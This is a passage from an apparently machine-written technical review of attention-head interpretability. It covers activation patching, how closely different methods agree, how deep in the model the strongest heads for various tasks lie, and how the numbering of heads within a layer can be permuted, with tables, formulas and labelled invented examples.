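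Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, looked for the group of heads with the largest joint effect on gender bias. They patched pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and found that some pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects, while others had a smaller one. They then compared three ways of choosing a group. Top-k selection takes the heads with the highest individual scores. Greedy search adds one head at a time, as Vig and colleagues did. Their own method assigns each head a value between 0 (untouched) and 1 (fully patched), adjusts all the values at once by gradient descent, and penalises intermediate values until each head is either in or out of the group.

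The methods select noticeably different groups of heads. In GPT-2 small, the heads chosen by gradient descent had a Jaccard overlap (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) of 0.64 with those from the greedy search and 0.44 with the top-k heads. For groups of equal size, that means sharing about 78% and 61% of their heads. The gradient descent heads therefore overlap more with those from the greedy search, which also takes interactions into account, than with the top-k heads, which are chosen by individual scores.

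Yan and colleagues report that top-k selection falls further behind as models grow. The table shows the joint effect when each method is allowed to patch 40% of the heads.

| Model | Winogender: top-k | Winogender: gradient | Gain | Winobias: top-k | Winobias: gradient | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 0.0128 | 0.0137 | 7% | 0.0181 | 0.0190 | 5% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.044 | 0.049 | 11% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 4% |
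| GPT-2 medium | 0.205 | 0.233 | 14% | 0.388 | 0.404 | 4% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.168 | 0.192 | 14% | 0.364 | 0.383 | 5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.188 | 0.212 | 13% | 0.539 | 0.576 | 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.044 | 0.050 | 14% | 0.092 | 0.097 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.366 | 2.449 | 569% | 0.415 | 2.747 | 562% |

The proportional gap on Winogender doubles between the distilled model and GPT-2 medium and then stops growing. On Winobias it hardly changes until GPT-2 XL. The trend with size is therefore weaker than it appears from the raw differences, and the gap is much larger in Llama-3.2-1B, which is smaller than GPT-2 XL. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-k heads at 10% on Winobias did worse (0.279) than the best of 1,000 random groups (0.322), so individual scores are a poor guide to the heads' combined effect in that model.

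For the GPT-2 models, the same results are decent evidence for individual scores. When each method can patch only 10% of the heads, the gradient method's advantage is between 1% and 6%, so a researcher who wants the strongest few heads loses little by choosing them by individual score. Ablation results are similarly mixed. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, zeroing the ten strongest heads together causes 0.96 times the summed damage of zeroing each one separately for one type of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others.

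A map made by patching one head at a time provides little evidence about whether there are interactions between components. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examined pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They compared the predictions of two hypothetical mechanisms that differ only by an interaction between the layers. In 171 of 185 runs, the mean squared difference between the predictions was more than ten times larger in the states reached by patching both layers than in those reached by patching only one. Two quite different mechanisms could therefore fit the same head map almost equally well.

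Kadu and colleagues tested one interaction directly and found that it was small. They changed an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit and checked whether a given replacement of a name mover's output still had the same effect. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its usual size, and 24 new prompts gave a similar result. They tested only this connection and treat the result as exploratory. The test also fixes the name mover's output, so it leaves out the main way an S-inhibition head influences a name mover, which is by changing that output.

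### Heads with an effect and heads that represent the concept

Another way to find the heads for a task is to look for those that represent it whatever the prompt looks like. Besides computing the AIE, Opiełka and colleagues recorded every head's output on 1,050 prompts in their three formats. For each head, they checked whether its outputs were more alike for two prompts about the same relation, such as antonyms, than for two about different relations, regardless of format. They ranked the heads by how well this held and compared that ranking with the AIE ranking.

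| Model | Heads in both top 5s | Both top 20s | Both top 100s | Expected by chance in both top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The strongest heads on the two lists are almost entirely different, though both kinds are in similar layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, a vector built from the concept heads makes "sweet" more likely as the opposite of "salty" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whether it comes from English, French or multiple-choice prompts. The function vector's effect is less consistent across these prompt types. However, the concept heads' vector has almost no effect when the prompt contains no examples, so these heads seem to strengthen a task that is already present rather than supply one.

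This evidence against head maps is weaker than it looks. The AIE measures a head's effect on the answer, and a head can represent a relation without affecting the answer. Even when Opiełka and colleagues patched across formats, they found none of the concept heads. The comparison does rule out reading an AIE map as a map of where the model stores a concept. Because the layers are similar, it also shows that a peak in the middle of a model is not specific to causal effects.

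### How far the methods agree

The most direct test is to run several methods on the same model and prompts. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, using GPT-2 small and 5,083 sentences like "The nurse said that". They used activation patching for each head, an automated search that removes connections as long as the model's behaviour stays the same (ACDC), and a learned mask similar to the dials of Yan and colleagues. Five of the top ten heads were common to all three lists, whereas three random lists of ten from the model's 144 heads would rarely share even one.

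These heads are mostly in the last layers, though, whereas Vig and colleagues found the strongest heads for gender bias in the middle of the same model, in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the dataset explains the difference, since Vig and colleagues tested heads on Winobias and Winogender. The interventions also differed, which could also explain it. Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues replaced outputs, and only at the last position, so their method measures no effect for a head that acts only earlier in the sentence.

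Attribution patching and real patching also agree on the top heads in large models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares the two methods on the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. They share 19 of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150, and their effect sizes correlate at 0.983. The rank correlation over all heads is only 0.60, again because many heads have almost no effect.

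Automated searches for whole circuits are less stable. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), ACDC finds substantially different circuits when it goes through the heads of a layer in a different order, and EAP finds different circuits when the names in the IOI prompts change. Coding errors can change the results even more. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* examines existing code that ablated heads at the wrong point in the layer. On a copying task, the scores from that code had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct scores, and the two sets of top-five heads did not overlap.

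The type of ablation seems to matter more when an experiment ablates more of the model. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose example sums are all one too high. When the few heads responsible are ablated, the model returns to ordinary addition every time, whether the heads' outputs are replaced with zeros, an average or the values from another prompt. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) keeps a small circuit and replaces everything else. Its circuits for completing Python documentation were built using activations from corrupted prompts. When averages are used instead, accuracy is 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

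The identity of the few strongest heads is the most reliable feature of a head map, as long as the prompts, the corruption and the direction of patching stay the same. The finding that most heads have little effect when patched alone is also reliable. The order of the weaker heads, the share of the effect that a group accounts for, and the presence of negative heads all depend on the method. The depth of the peak does too, so it is risky to compare the layers found by Vig and colleagues with those found by Todd and colleagues as if both studies measured the same thing.

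Comparisons that use one method throughout, such as the one between Llama and Qwen2.5, avoid most of these problems, but the same method can still distort two models by different amounts. On IOI with unrelated names, corrupting and restoring agree moderately in GPT-2 small and hardly at all in GPT-2 medium. A difference between those two models on either measure alone could therefore come from interactions within each model rather than from where the important heads are.

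## Where in depth the strongest heads lie

When the strongest heads for a behaviour lie near the middle of a model, it may be because the model does most of its processing there whatever the task, or because those heads perform a step that has to come after some steps and before others. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small helps separate these explanations because researchers know what many of its heads do and can compare heads with different functions within one model.

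### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The IOI task is to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom reached the office, Tom handed the keys to" with the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. A model can solve the task by finding the names so far, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

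Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Depth | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0-1, 0-10, 3-0 | 0–0.25 | At the second "Tom", attend to the first "Tom" and record where it is |
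| Previous-token | 2-2, 4-11 | 0.17–0.33 | Copy information about the first "Tom" to the next token, "reached" |
| Induction | 5-5, 5-8, 5-9, 6-9 | 0.42–0.50 | At the second "Tom", attend to "reached" and also record where the first "Tom" is |
| S-inhibition | 7-3, 7-9, 8-6, 8-10 | 0.58–0.67 | Carry this record to the last token, where it steers the name movers away from "Tom" |
| Name mover | 9-6, 9-9, 10-0 | 0.75–0.83 | Attend to "Anna" and raise its logit |
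| Negative name mover | 10-7, 11-10 | 0.83–0.92 | Attend to "Anna" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9-0, 9-7, 10-1, 10-2, 10-6, 10-10, 11-2, 11-9 | 0.75–0.92 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The circuit has heads in every layer except layer 1. The 18 heads other than the eight backups have a mean layer of 6.1, a depth of 0.50, but only one of them is in layer 6. The mean depth is therefore a poor guide to where nearly all of the circuit's heads are.

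Any model that solves the task this way must have these heads in the same order, with the S-inhibition heads after the heads that detect the repetition and before the name movers. But the longest chain in the table, from previous-token heads through induction and S-inhibition heads to name movers, needs only four layers. An 80-layer model could fit it near the input or near the output, so a head's job constrains its place in the chain much more than its depth.

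Heads in the first half of the model are also essential. They supply most of the information that later heads use, although none of them writes the answer. The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "Tom" and the name itself. When Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "Tom" received the higher logit. Replacing the name signal with that of a random name lowered the difference only to 2.45. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in the outputs of those heads produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads.

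The circuit cannot show where another model would do the same jobs. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, again only a few heads had a direct effect on the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names, so that model may solve the task differently.

### Induction heads and FV heads in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and FV heads across 12 models: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. The models have 70 million to 7 billion parameters and 6 to 48 layers. They scored heads as induction heads by their attention on 50 random tokens repeated once, and as FV heads by their AIE over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, then took the top 2% by each score.

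The induction heads were generally in the early-middle layers, and the FV heads were slightly deeper. The induction heads in the IOI circuit are similarly placed, at 0.42 to 0.50 of the model's depth, and Todd and colleagues also found their FV heads in the early-middle or middle layers. Some of the gap in depth between the two kinds could come from the scoring, because the AIE tends to be higher for the last head in a chain.

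Seven models had no heads in both sets, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. This is weak evidence for the smallest models, since 2% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is only three. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, each set contains about 20, and two random sets of that size would share 0.4 heads on average. The two scores are also clearly related. In most models, the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, or a rank of roughly 50 to 100 in a model with 1,024 heads.

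The training history of the Pythia models suggests why. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads at eight checkpoints and found that induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads near step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early in training that fell as their FV scores rose, and no head changed from an FV head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone towards the more complex FV mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is divided. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the ablations, in which removing FV heads with low induction scores still substantially reduced accuracy on prompts with examples.

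A head stays in the same layer throughout training, so an FV head that began as an induction head is in a layer that suited induction. This may partly explain why FV heads and induction heads are so close in depth. If so, FV heads that never had high induction scores should be deeper on average than those that began as induction heads, which would be easy to check.

### Retrieval heads and the bias towards late layers

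Retrieval heads fetch information from a long prompt. The usual test is to hide a short statement, the needle, in thousands of tokens of unrelated text and ask the model about it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) used questions whose answer the model has to infer from the needle's meaning. For example, if the needle places Yuki next to a particular museum, the question might be who has been to the city where that museum stands.

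They scored each head by how much it raises the answer's logit directly. Let $\alpha_j$ be the head's attention weight on token $j$, $\mathbf{w}_j$ the vector it would write if it attended only to that token, and $\mathbf{u}_y$ the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer. The contribution from token $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\,\mathbf{u}_y^\top \mathbf{w}_j$$

The score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the needle minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the other text. In the worked example, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the logit and 12 average tokens from elsewhere contribute 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5.

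The table shows where the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are in six models. Each group consists of the query heads that share a KV head.

| Model | Layers in model | Layers of the top ten groups | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29–34 | 0.81–0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 30–38 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 54–62 | 0.84–0.97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 41–53 | 0.66–0.85 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 64 | 27–57 | 0.42–0.89 |
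| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0–47 | 0–0.98 |

The selected heads matter for the task. Disabling the top 50 in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

But a score based on the direct path to the output favours late layers, because it leaves out a head's effects through later heads and MLPs, and early heads have more of these after them. In the IOI circuit, the same kind of measurement finds only the name movers and negative name movers, all in the last three layers, and misses the heads that steer their attention away from the wrong name. Gema and colleagues acknowledged this bias and made two checks.

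The analysis of Gemma-3-27B used the tuned lens, which learns a linear map for each layer from the residual stream to the model's final prediction. This accounts for some of the processing in later layers, though a linear map cannot capture what the MLPs do. The high scores were still in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 also stood out.

The other check, activation patching, includes the indirect paths. Gema and colleagues removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head at a time, and measured how much the answer's logit rose relative to that of its strongest competitor. In Qwen3-8B, the top ten heads were in layers 22 to 35 (relative depth 0.61 to 0.97), mostly 33 to 35. In Gemma-3-12B, they were in layers 35 to 45 (relative depth 0.73 to 0.94), mostly near 41.

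So retrieval heads probably do sit late in the network, at least in these two models. It is less certain which heads they are, since the top tens from patching and from the direct score shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Patching also found none of the layer-0 heads that make Gemma-3-12B look so different from Qwen3 in the table, so much of the apparent difference between the families may come from the direct score. Gema and colleagues did not patch OLMo-3.1-32B, whose wider spread could be genuine. They also only restored heads, which credits the heads at the end of a chain. Corrupting heads on the intact prompt would be a stronger test of whether earlier heads matter.

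An older method credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model outputs. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, this method also picks out heads in early to middle layers. However, disabling its top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B only reduced the overlap to 0.292, so these heads seem to matter less when the model has to infer the answer instead of copying it.

### Relations between objects

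*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take images as well as text. The model sees two pictures that share a made-up label and a pattern, such as a small, a large and a small shape. It then chooses which of two more pictures should get the same label. One repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the old objects in a different pattern. The task has no official right answer, but adults tend to choose the matching pattern and young children the familiar objects.

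Minegishi and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by swapping the order of the two candidates and patching each head at the last token from one order into the other. Patching most heads had almost no effect. For each of six models, the table shows the head that pushes most strongly toward the relational choice, the change in logit difference from patching it, and how often the model chooses the relation when it answers directly.

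| Model | Head | Effect | Depth | Relational choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 21-5 | −1.27 | 0.50 | 74.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 28-12 | −1.02 | 0.93 | 99.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 17-27 | −0.44 | 0.61 | 28.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 28-29 | −0.82 | 0.58 | 54.1% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55-23 | −1.36 | 0.86 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20-24 | −0.32 | 0.71 | – |

Minegishi and colleagues report these depths as 0.51 to 0.97, which is consistent with dividing the layer index by the number of layers minus one. Dividing by the number of layers instead gives 0.50 to 0.93. In a seventh model, Gemma-4-31B, the strongest relational head is in layer 58 of 60, a depth of 0.97.

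This is a large range for one task and one method, even within the Gemma-4 family. Each depth is that of a single head, and five of the models had only 30 trials each, so some depths could change if a close runner-up turned out to be the strongest head. In Gemma-4-26B, for instance, two of the three strongest relational heads are in layer 28 but the other is in layer 19.

The strongest head is at a depth of 0.86 or more in the three models that choose the relation almost every time, and between 0.50 and 0.61 in the three with lower rates. A model that often picks the familiar objects may not complete the comparison. If so, its strongest head might do an earlier part of the task than the strongest head in a successful model. The three successful models are also the largest of the six with known rates, so these results cannot separate success from size.

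Within one model, the depth of the strongest heads clearly depends on what they do. In Gemma-4-26B, head 12-11 most favours the familiar objects and is at a depth of 0.40, while the strongest relational head is at 0.93. In Gemma-4-31B, the strongest object heads are at about 0.50. The object and relational heads were found in the same patching runs, so neither the method nor the prompts can explain the difference in depth between them.

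The relational heads are necessary when Gemma-4-26B answers directly. Setting the three strongest to zero reduced relational choices from 100% to 50%, which is chance. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rate returned to 100% with the heads still disabled. But the experiment that swaps the candidates could overstate how late the comparison happens, because the swap also changes the letter of the answer. A late head that only carries "A" or "B" to the output would have a large effect even if earlier heads had already compared the pictures.

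### Questions in two steps and injected tasks

Questions that need two facts let researchers look for separate stages in a model. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 large on prompts such as one asking who is head of state in Fernando Santos's country. The model first has to find the country, Portugal, which they call the bridge entity, and then its head of state. They replaced Santos with Lionel Messi, restored each component in turn across 100 cases, and measured how much this recovered the bridge entity and the final answer.

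Some heads mainly restored the bridge entity, others mainly restored the final answer, and many did both. The bridge heads tended to be in earlier layers than the final-answer heads, as expected if the model works through the question in order. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because Zhao and colleagues measured the bridge effects on a prompt that asks only for the country. A head that restores Portugal on that prompt may not do so when the model answers the full question.

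They also used EAP-IG to score the components over 100 two-step questions. MLPs dominated the early layers, and the attention heads were strong in layers 29 to 35 of 36, a depth of 0.81 to 0.97. Vig and colleagues had found the strongest heads for gender bias in layers 15 and 16 of the same model. This big difference may not be due to the task alone, because Vig and colleagues also used a different method, patching attention weights.

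The middle layers are considered important partly because function vectors stop working when added more than about two thirds of the way through a model. This suggested that later heads could no longer use information about the task. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They used gradient descent to train a vector for each layer that would make the right answer as likely as possible when added to a prompt without examples.

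The trained vectors outperformed function vectors at every layer, averaged over seven datasets. In the early layers they matched or exceeded the model's accuracy with examples, and they still had some effect in the late layers, where function vectors fail. Yang and colleagues found that the vectors act mainly through the value and output matrices of later attention heads, and that a small subset of heads matters most.

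The drop after two thirds of the model's depth therefore seems to be partly a property of the extracted vectors, so it is weaker evidence than it first appeared that heads must convey the task by that point. However, a trained vector can contain things that no head in the model would write. Four of the seven datasets are also classification tasks, in which a late vector could help just by making the permitted labels more likely.

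### The middle-layer claim across tasks

The table puts these results next to earlier ones, ordered roughly from the input to the output.

| Job | Model | Method | Depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a repeated name | GPT-2 small | Path patching | 0–0.50 | Wang and colleagues |
| Induction | 12 models | Attention on repeated tokens | early-middle | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Conveying a task from examples | 12 models | Restoring (AIE) | slightly deeper | Yin and Steinhardt |
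| Conveying a task from examples | GPT-NeoX | Restoring (AIE) | 0.23–0.45 | Todd and colleagues |
| Linking a pronoun to a person | GPT-2 small | Patching attention weights | 0.33–0.42 | Vig and colleagues |
| Linking a pronoun to a person | GPT-2 large | Patching attention weights | 0.42–0.44 | Vig and colleagues |
| Favouring familiar objects | Two Gemma-4 models | Patching, last token | 0.40–0.52 | Minegishi and colleagues |
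| Steering the name movers | GPT-2 small | Path patching | 0.58–0.67 | Wang and colleagues |
| Favouring a shared relation | Seven vision-language models | Patching, last token | 0.50–0.97 | Minegishi and colleagues |
| Retrieving from a long text | Qwen3-8B | Restoring | 0.61–0.97 | Gema and colleagues |
| Retrieving from a long text | Gemma-3-12B | Restoring | 0.73–0.94 | Gema and colleagues |
| Copying a name to the output | GPT-2 small | Path patching | 0.75–0.83 | Wang and colleagues |
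| Answering in two steps | GPT-2 large | EAP-IG | 0.81–0.97 | Zhao and colleagues |

The depth of the strongest heads depends on their function. Heads that convey a task from examples or link a pronoun to a person are strongest in the middle layers, while heads that retrieve an answer or copy it to the output are mostly in the last third of the model. Some of the heads that detect a repeated name are in the first layer. The middle-layer pattern is therefore not a general rule, although early studies of head maps happened to concentrate on functions that fit it.

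Only some of these comparisons can separate the model from the job. Four studies gave several models the same task and measured them in the same way:

- Yin and Steinhardt found broadly the same arrangement of induction and FV heads in 12 models, but the models come from only three families.
- Xu and colleagues found the heads affected by corrupted examples deeper in Qwen2.5 than in Llama models.
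- Gema and colleagues found retrieval heads at similar depths in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B when they used patching.
- Minegishi and colleagues found the strongest relational head anywhere from halfway through the model to almost the last layer.

The results of Xu and colleagues are the best evidence that the depth of the strongest heads depends on the model, because they cover many significant heads in each model and not just the strongest one. The best evidence that depth depends on a head's job comes from comparisons within a model, namely the IOI circuit and the object and relational heads of Gemma-4. The differences in depth between jobs are at least as large as those between Llama and Qwen2.5.

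The two influences are compatible if the heads' jobs mostly determine their order and the model determines how deep the sequence lies. In the six models Xu and colleagues studied, the heads appear in the same order, but the sequence lies deeper in Qwen2.5. A difference in peak depth between two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the heads do. For example, FV heads lie at depths of 0.23 to 0.45 in GPT-NeoX and retrieval heads at 0.61 to 0.97 in Qwen3-8B, but this is not evidence that the two models are organised differently, because the heads do different jobs.

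## What a head's number within its layer means

A head map has layer on one axis and head index on the other, so strong heads with neighbouring indices can look like a cluster. In GPT-2 small, for example, two of the IOI circuit's induction heads in layer 5, 5-8 and 5-9, are next to each other. In a model with multi-head attention (MHA), this adjacency means nothing because the head index is only a label.

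### Why the heads of a layer can change places

The output of an MHA layer is a sum with one term per head, and each term depends only on the layer's input and on that head's own four matrices, $W_i^Q$, $W_i^K$, $W_i^V$ and $W_i^O$. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use this to show that the heads can change places. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the numbers 1 to $J$, where $J$ is the number of heads in the layer. Build a second model in which head $i$ has all four matrices of the old head $\pi(i)$:

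$$W_i'^{\,Q} = W_{\pi(i)}^Q,\quad W_i'^{\,K} = W_{\pi(i)}^K,\quad W_i'^{\,V} = W_{\pi(i)}^V,\quad W_i'^{\,O} = W_{\pi(i)}^O$$

The new sum has the same terms in a different order, so the layer adds the same update to the residual stream for every input. Every later component then receives the same input, and the model makes the same predictions. The four matrices have to move together, along with any bias terms. If the blocks of $W^O$ stayed where they were, each head's result would pass through another head's output matrix.

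Reordering the heads within a layer changes the head map but not the model's behaviour. Swapping heads 5-8 and 5-0, for example, would separate the pair of neighbours on the map. The heads in each layer of GPT-2 small can be ordered in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, and each of the 12 layers can use a different order. The layers themselves cannot be reordered this way, because each one takes the output of earlier layers as input.

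The proof shows only that all orderings work equally well, but training is normally also equally likely to produce each one. Developers normally draw the initial weights of all the heads in a layer from the same distribution, and the usual optimisers update them by the same rule, so each head starts with the same chance of becoming, say, an induction head. If three of the 12 heads in a layer are strong, the probability that at least two are neighbours is 45%, so the neighbouring pair in layer 5 is unremarkable.

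The top heads' share of the effect, the entropy and the weighted mean depth do not depend on how the heads are numbered.

### Grouped queries and distance penalties

GQA allows fewer orderings. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Venkatesh studied, each layer has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads. Query heads 0 to 5 use the first KV head and 6 to 11 use the second. Moving query head 3 to position 8 would combine its queries with the wrong keys and values, so a reordering has to keep each group of six together. The two groups can change places, and the heads within each group can take any of 6! = 720 orders:

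$$2 \times (6!)^2 = 1{,}036{,}800$$

That is 462 times fewer than under MHA. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a smaller set of 1,440, in which every group has the same internal order. The architecture doesn't require the groups to share an order, because heads within one group can swap places without affecting the other group.

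In a GQA model, the head index therefore shows which heads share keys and values, but the order of the groups has no meaning. Neighbouring strong heads may reflect that sharing, as with the bands of equal scores in Venkatesh's head maps of Qwen2.5. But strong heads don't always cluster this way. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that the retrieval heads in GQA models are spread across the groups.

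ALiBi (attention with linear biases) is a different kind of exception. It gives the model information about word order by lowering each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The score that head $i$ gives to a token $d$ positions back is

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m_i\, d$$

where the slope $m_i$ is fixed in advance and differs from head to head. With eight heads, the standard slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a token 20 positions back, the first head subtracts 10 from the score, which multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by about 0.00005. The last head subtracts 0.08, which multiplies it by 0.92. The first head can hardly look beyond nearby words unless its learned scores are very large, while the last can easily retrieve something from far back.

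Swapping the learned weights of these two heads would change the model's function unless their slopes were swapped too. Since the slopes follow the numbering, a head's index in an ALiBi model is informative even before training, and neighbouring heads could be strong because they work at similar distances. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen use, treat every head the same way. They restrict how the weights inside a head can be rewritten, but not the order of the heads.

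### The same number in related models

A layer and head number refer to the same head in every checkpoint of a training run, because training updates each head's weights in place. The same is true of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Zhang and Goldstein note that related models keep their head order in almost all real cases, including every model in the benchmark they used.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses head numbers to track retrieval heads through continued pre-training. In its 0.6-billion-parameter models with a head dimension of 128, the average count of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7, and all the earlier ones remained retrieval heads. The models have about 96 heads in the layers it examined, so random sets of 4 and 7 would share only 0.3 heads on average. A head's function can change while its number stays the same, as with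 the FV heads that began as induction heads.

Head numbers can carry over between models of different sizes if developers made one from the other. Meta pruned Llama-3.2-1B from Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Goldstein compared the weights and found that the smaller model's 16 layers came from layers 0 to 5, every third layer from 8 to 29, and layers 30 and 31 of the original 32. Layer 5 kept its number, but its relative depth rose from 0.16 to 0.31. SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by the last 24, so the middle 16 layers occur twice. A strong head in layer 10 of Mistral would have copies in layers 10 and 26 of SOLAR, though later training may have changed what either copy does.

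### Matching heads by behaviour

Head numbers don't correspond between two models trained separately from different random weights, even if the models have the same architecture and training data. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) therefore searches for the relevant heads separately in each size of Qwen3-VL. The 4B and 8B versions both have 36 layers of 32 heads, so someone could easily reuse one version's head numbers for the other by mistake.

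In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) match heads between models by where they attend. They give two models the same prompts, record each head's attention weights for every pair of tokens, and compute the cosine similarity between heads' weights. Attention weights suit this comparison because they refer to the tokens of the prompt, whereas each model represents information in its residual stream in its own way. They match head $i$ in one model to whichever head $j$ in the same layer of the other model has the highest $\bar s_{ij}$, the similarity between the two heads averaged over prompts.

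In this invented example, each model has three heads in the layer:

| | Model B, head 0 | Model B, head 1 | Model B, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, head 0 | 0.31 | **0.92** | 0.40 |
| Model A, head 1 | 0.35 | 0.44 | **0.88** |
| Model A, head 2 | **0.90** | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Heads in models A and B have an average similarity of 0.90 when paired with their best matches, but only 0.37 when paired by number. Pairing by number can therefore make the models seem to have learned different things. A researcher would reorder model B's heads to line up with their best matches in model A before comparing the two head maps.

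Bali and colleagues trained up to 50 copies of each of their small GPT-style models, changing only the random seed. In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average similarity between a head and its best match in the same layer of another copy was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. When they allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched one in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often matched one in a neighbouring layer. FV heads are mostly in the middle layers, so some of them may have no close counterpart in another model, even one with the same architecture and training data. However, the largest models in the study had only 124 million parameters, and training with weight decay made the heads considerably more stable across seeds.

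The method can also give two heads the same partner, and heads that attend to the same tokens may still copy different information from them. Li and Shen avoid both problems by comparing weights and pairing heads one-to-one. A head's query and key matrices can change in ways that cancel out, so Li and Shen compare the product $W_i^Q W_i^{K\top}$, which determines where the head attends, and the product $W_i^V W_i^O$, which determines what it writes. They first rotate one model's residual stream to line up with the other's, then choose the pairing with the smallest total difference. This comparison is more complete, but similar weights do not guarantee similar indirect effects, which also depend on the rest of the model.

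### Testing whether the index carries signal

Suppose that two models have the same number of layers and heads, and their head maps look alike. The similarity may come entirely from the layers, as in this invented example with effects in hundredths:

| | Model A, heads 0–2 | Model B, heads 0–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Layer 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 10, 13 |

Over all six heads, the scores have a correlation of 0.95, because both models have much larger effects in layer 2. Within each layer, the correlation is zero. To isolate the head index, one can subtract each layer's mean before correlating the two maps. If $s_{\ell j}$ and $t_{\ell j}$ are the scores in the two models, and a bar marks a layer's mean, then

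$$r = \frac{\sum_{\ell,j}(s_{\ell j}-\bar s_\ell)(t_{\ell j}-\bar t_\ell)}{\sqrt{\sum_{\ell,j}(s_{\ell j}-\bar s_\ell)^2\;\sum_{\ell,j}(t_{\ell j}-\bar t_\ell)^2}}$$

The test then shuffles the scores within each layer of one map, recomputes $r$, and repeats this $K$ times. Every shuffle keeps the depth profile and destroys any link between head numbers. If $b$ of the $K$ recomputed values of $r$ are at least as high as the original, the p-value is $(b+1)/(K+1)$.

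For GQA models, the shuffles should keep the heads in each group together. Heads that share keys and values may have similar scores, so treating them as unrelated would make a chance match look too significant. The same approach can test for a cluster in a single map, using the number of neighbouring pairs among the strong heads instead of $r$.

### The entropy patterns of two Qwen3 models

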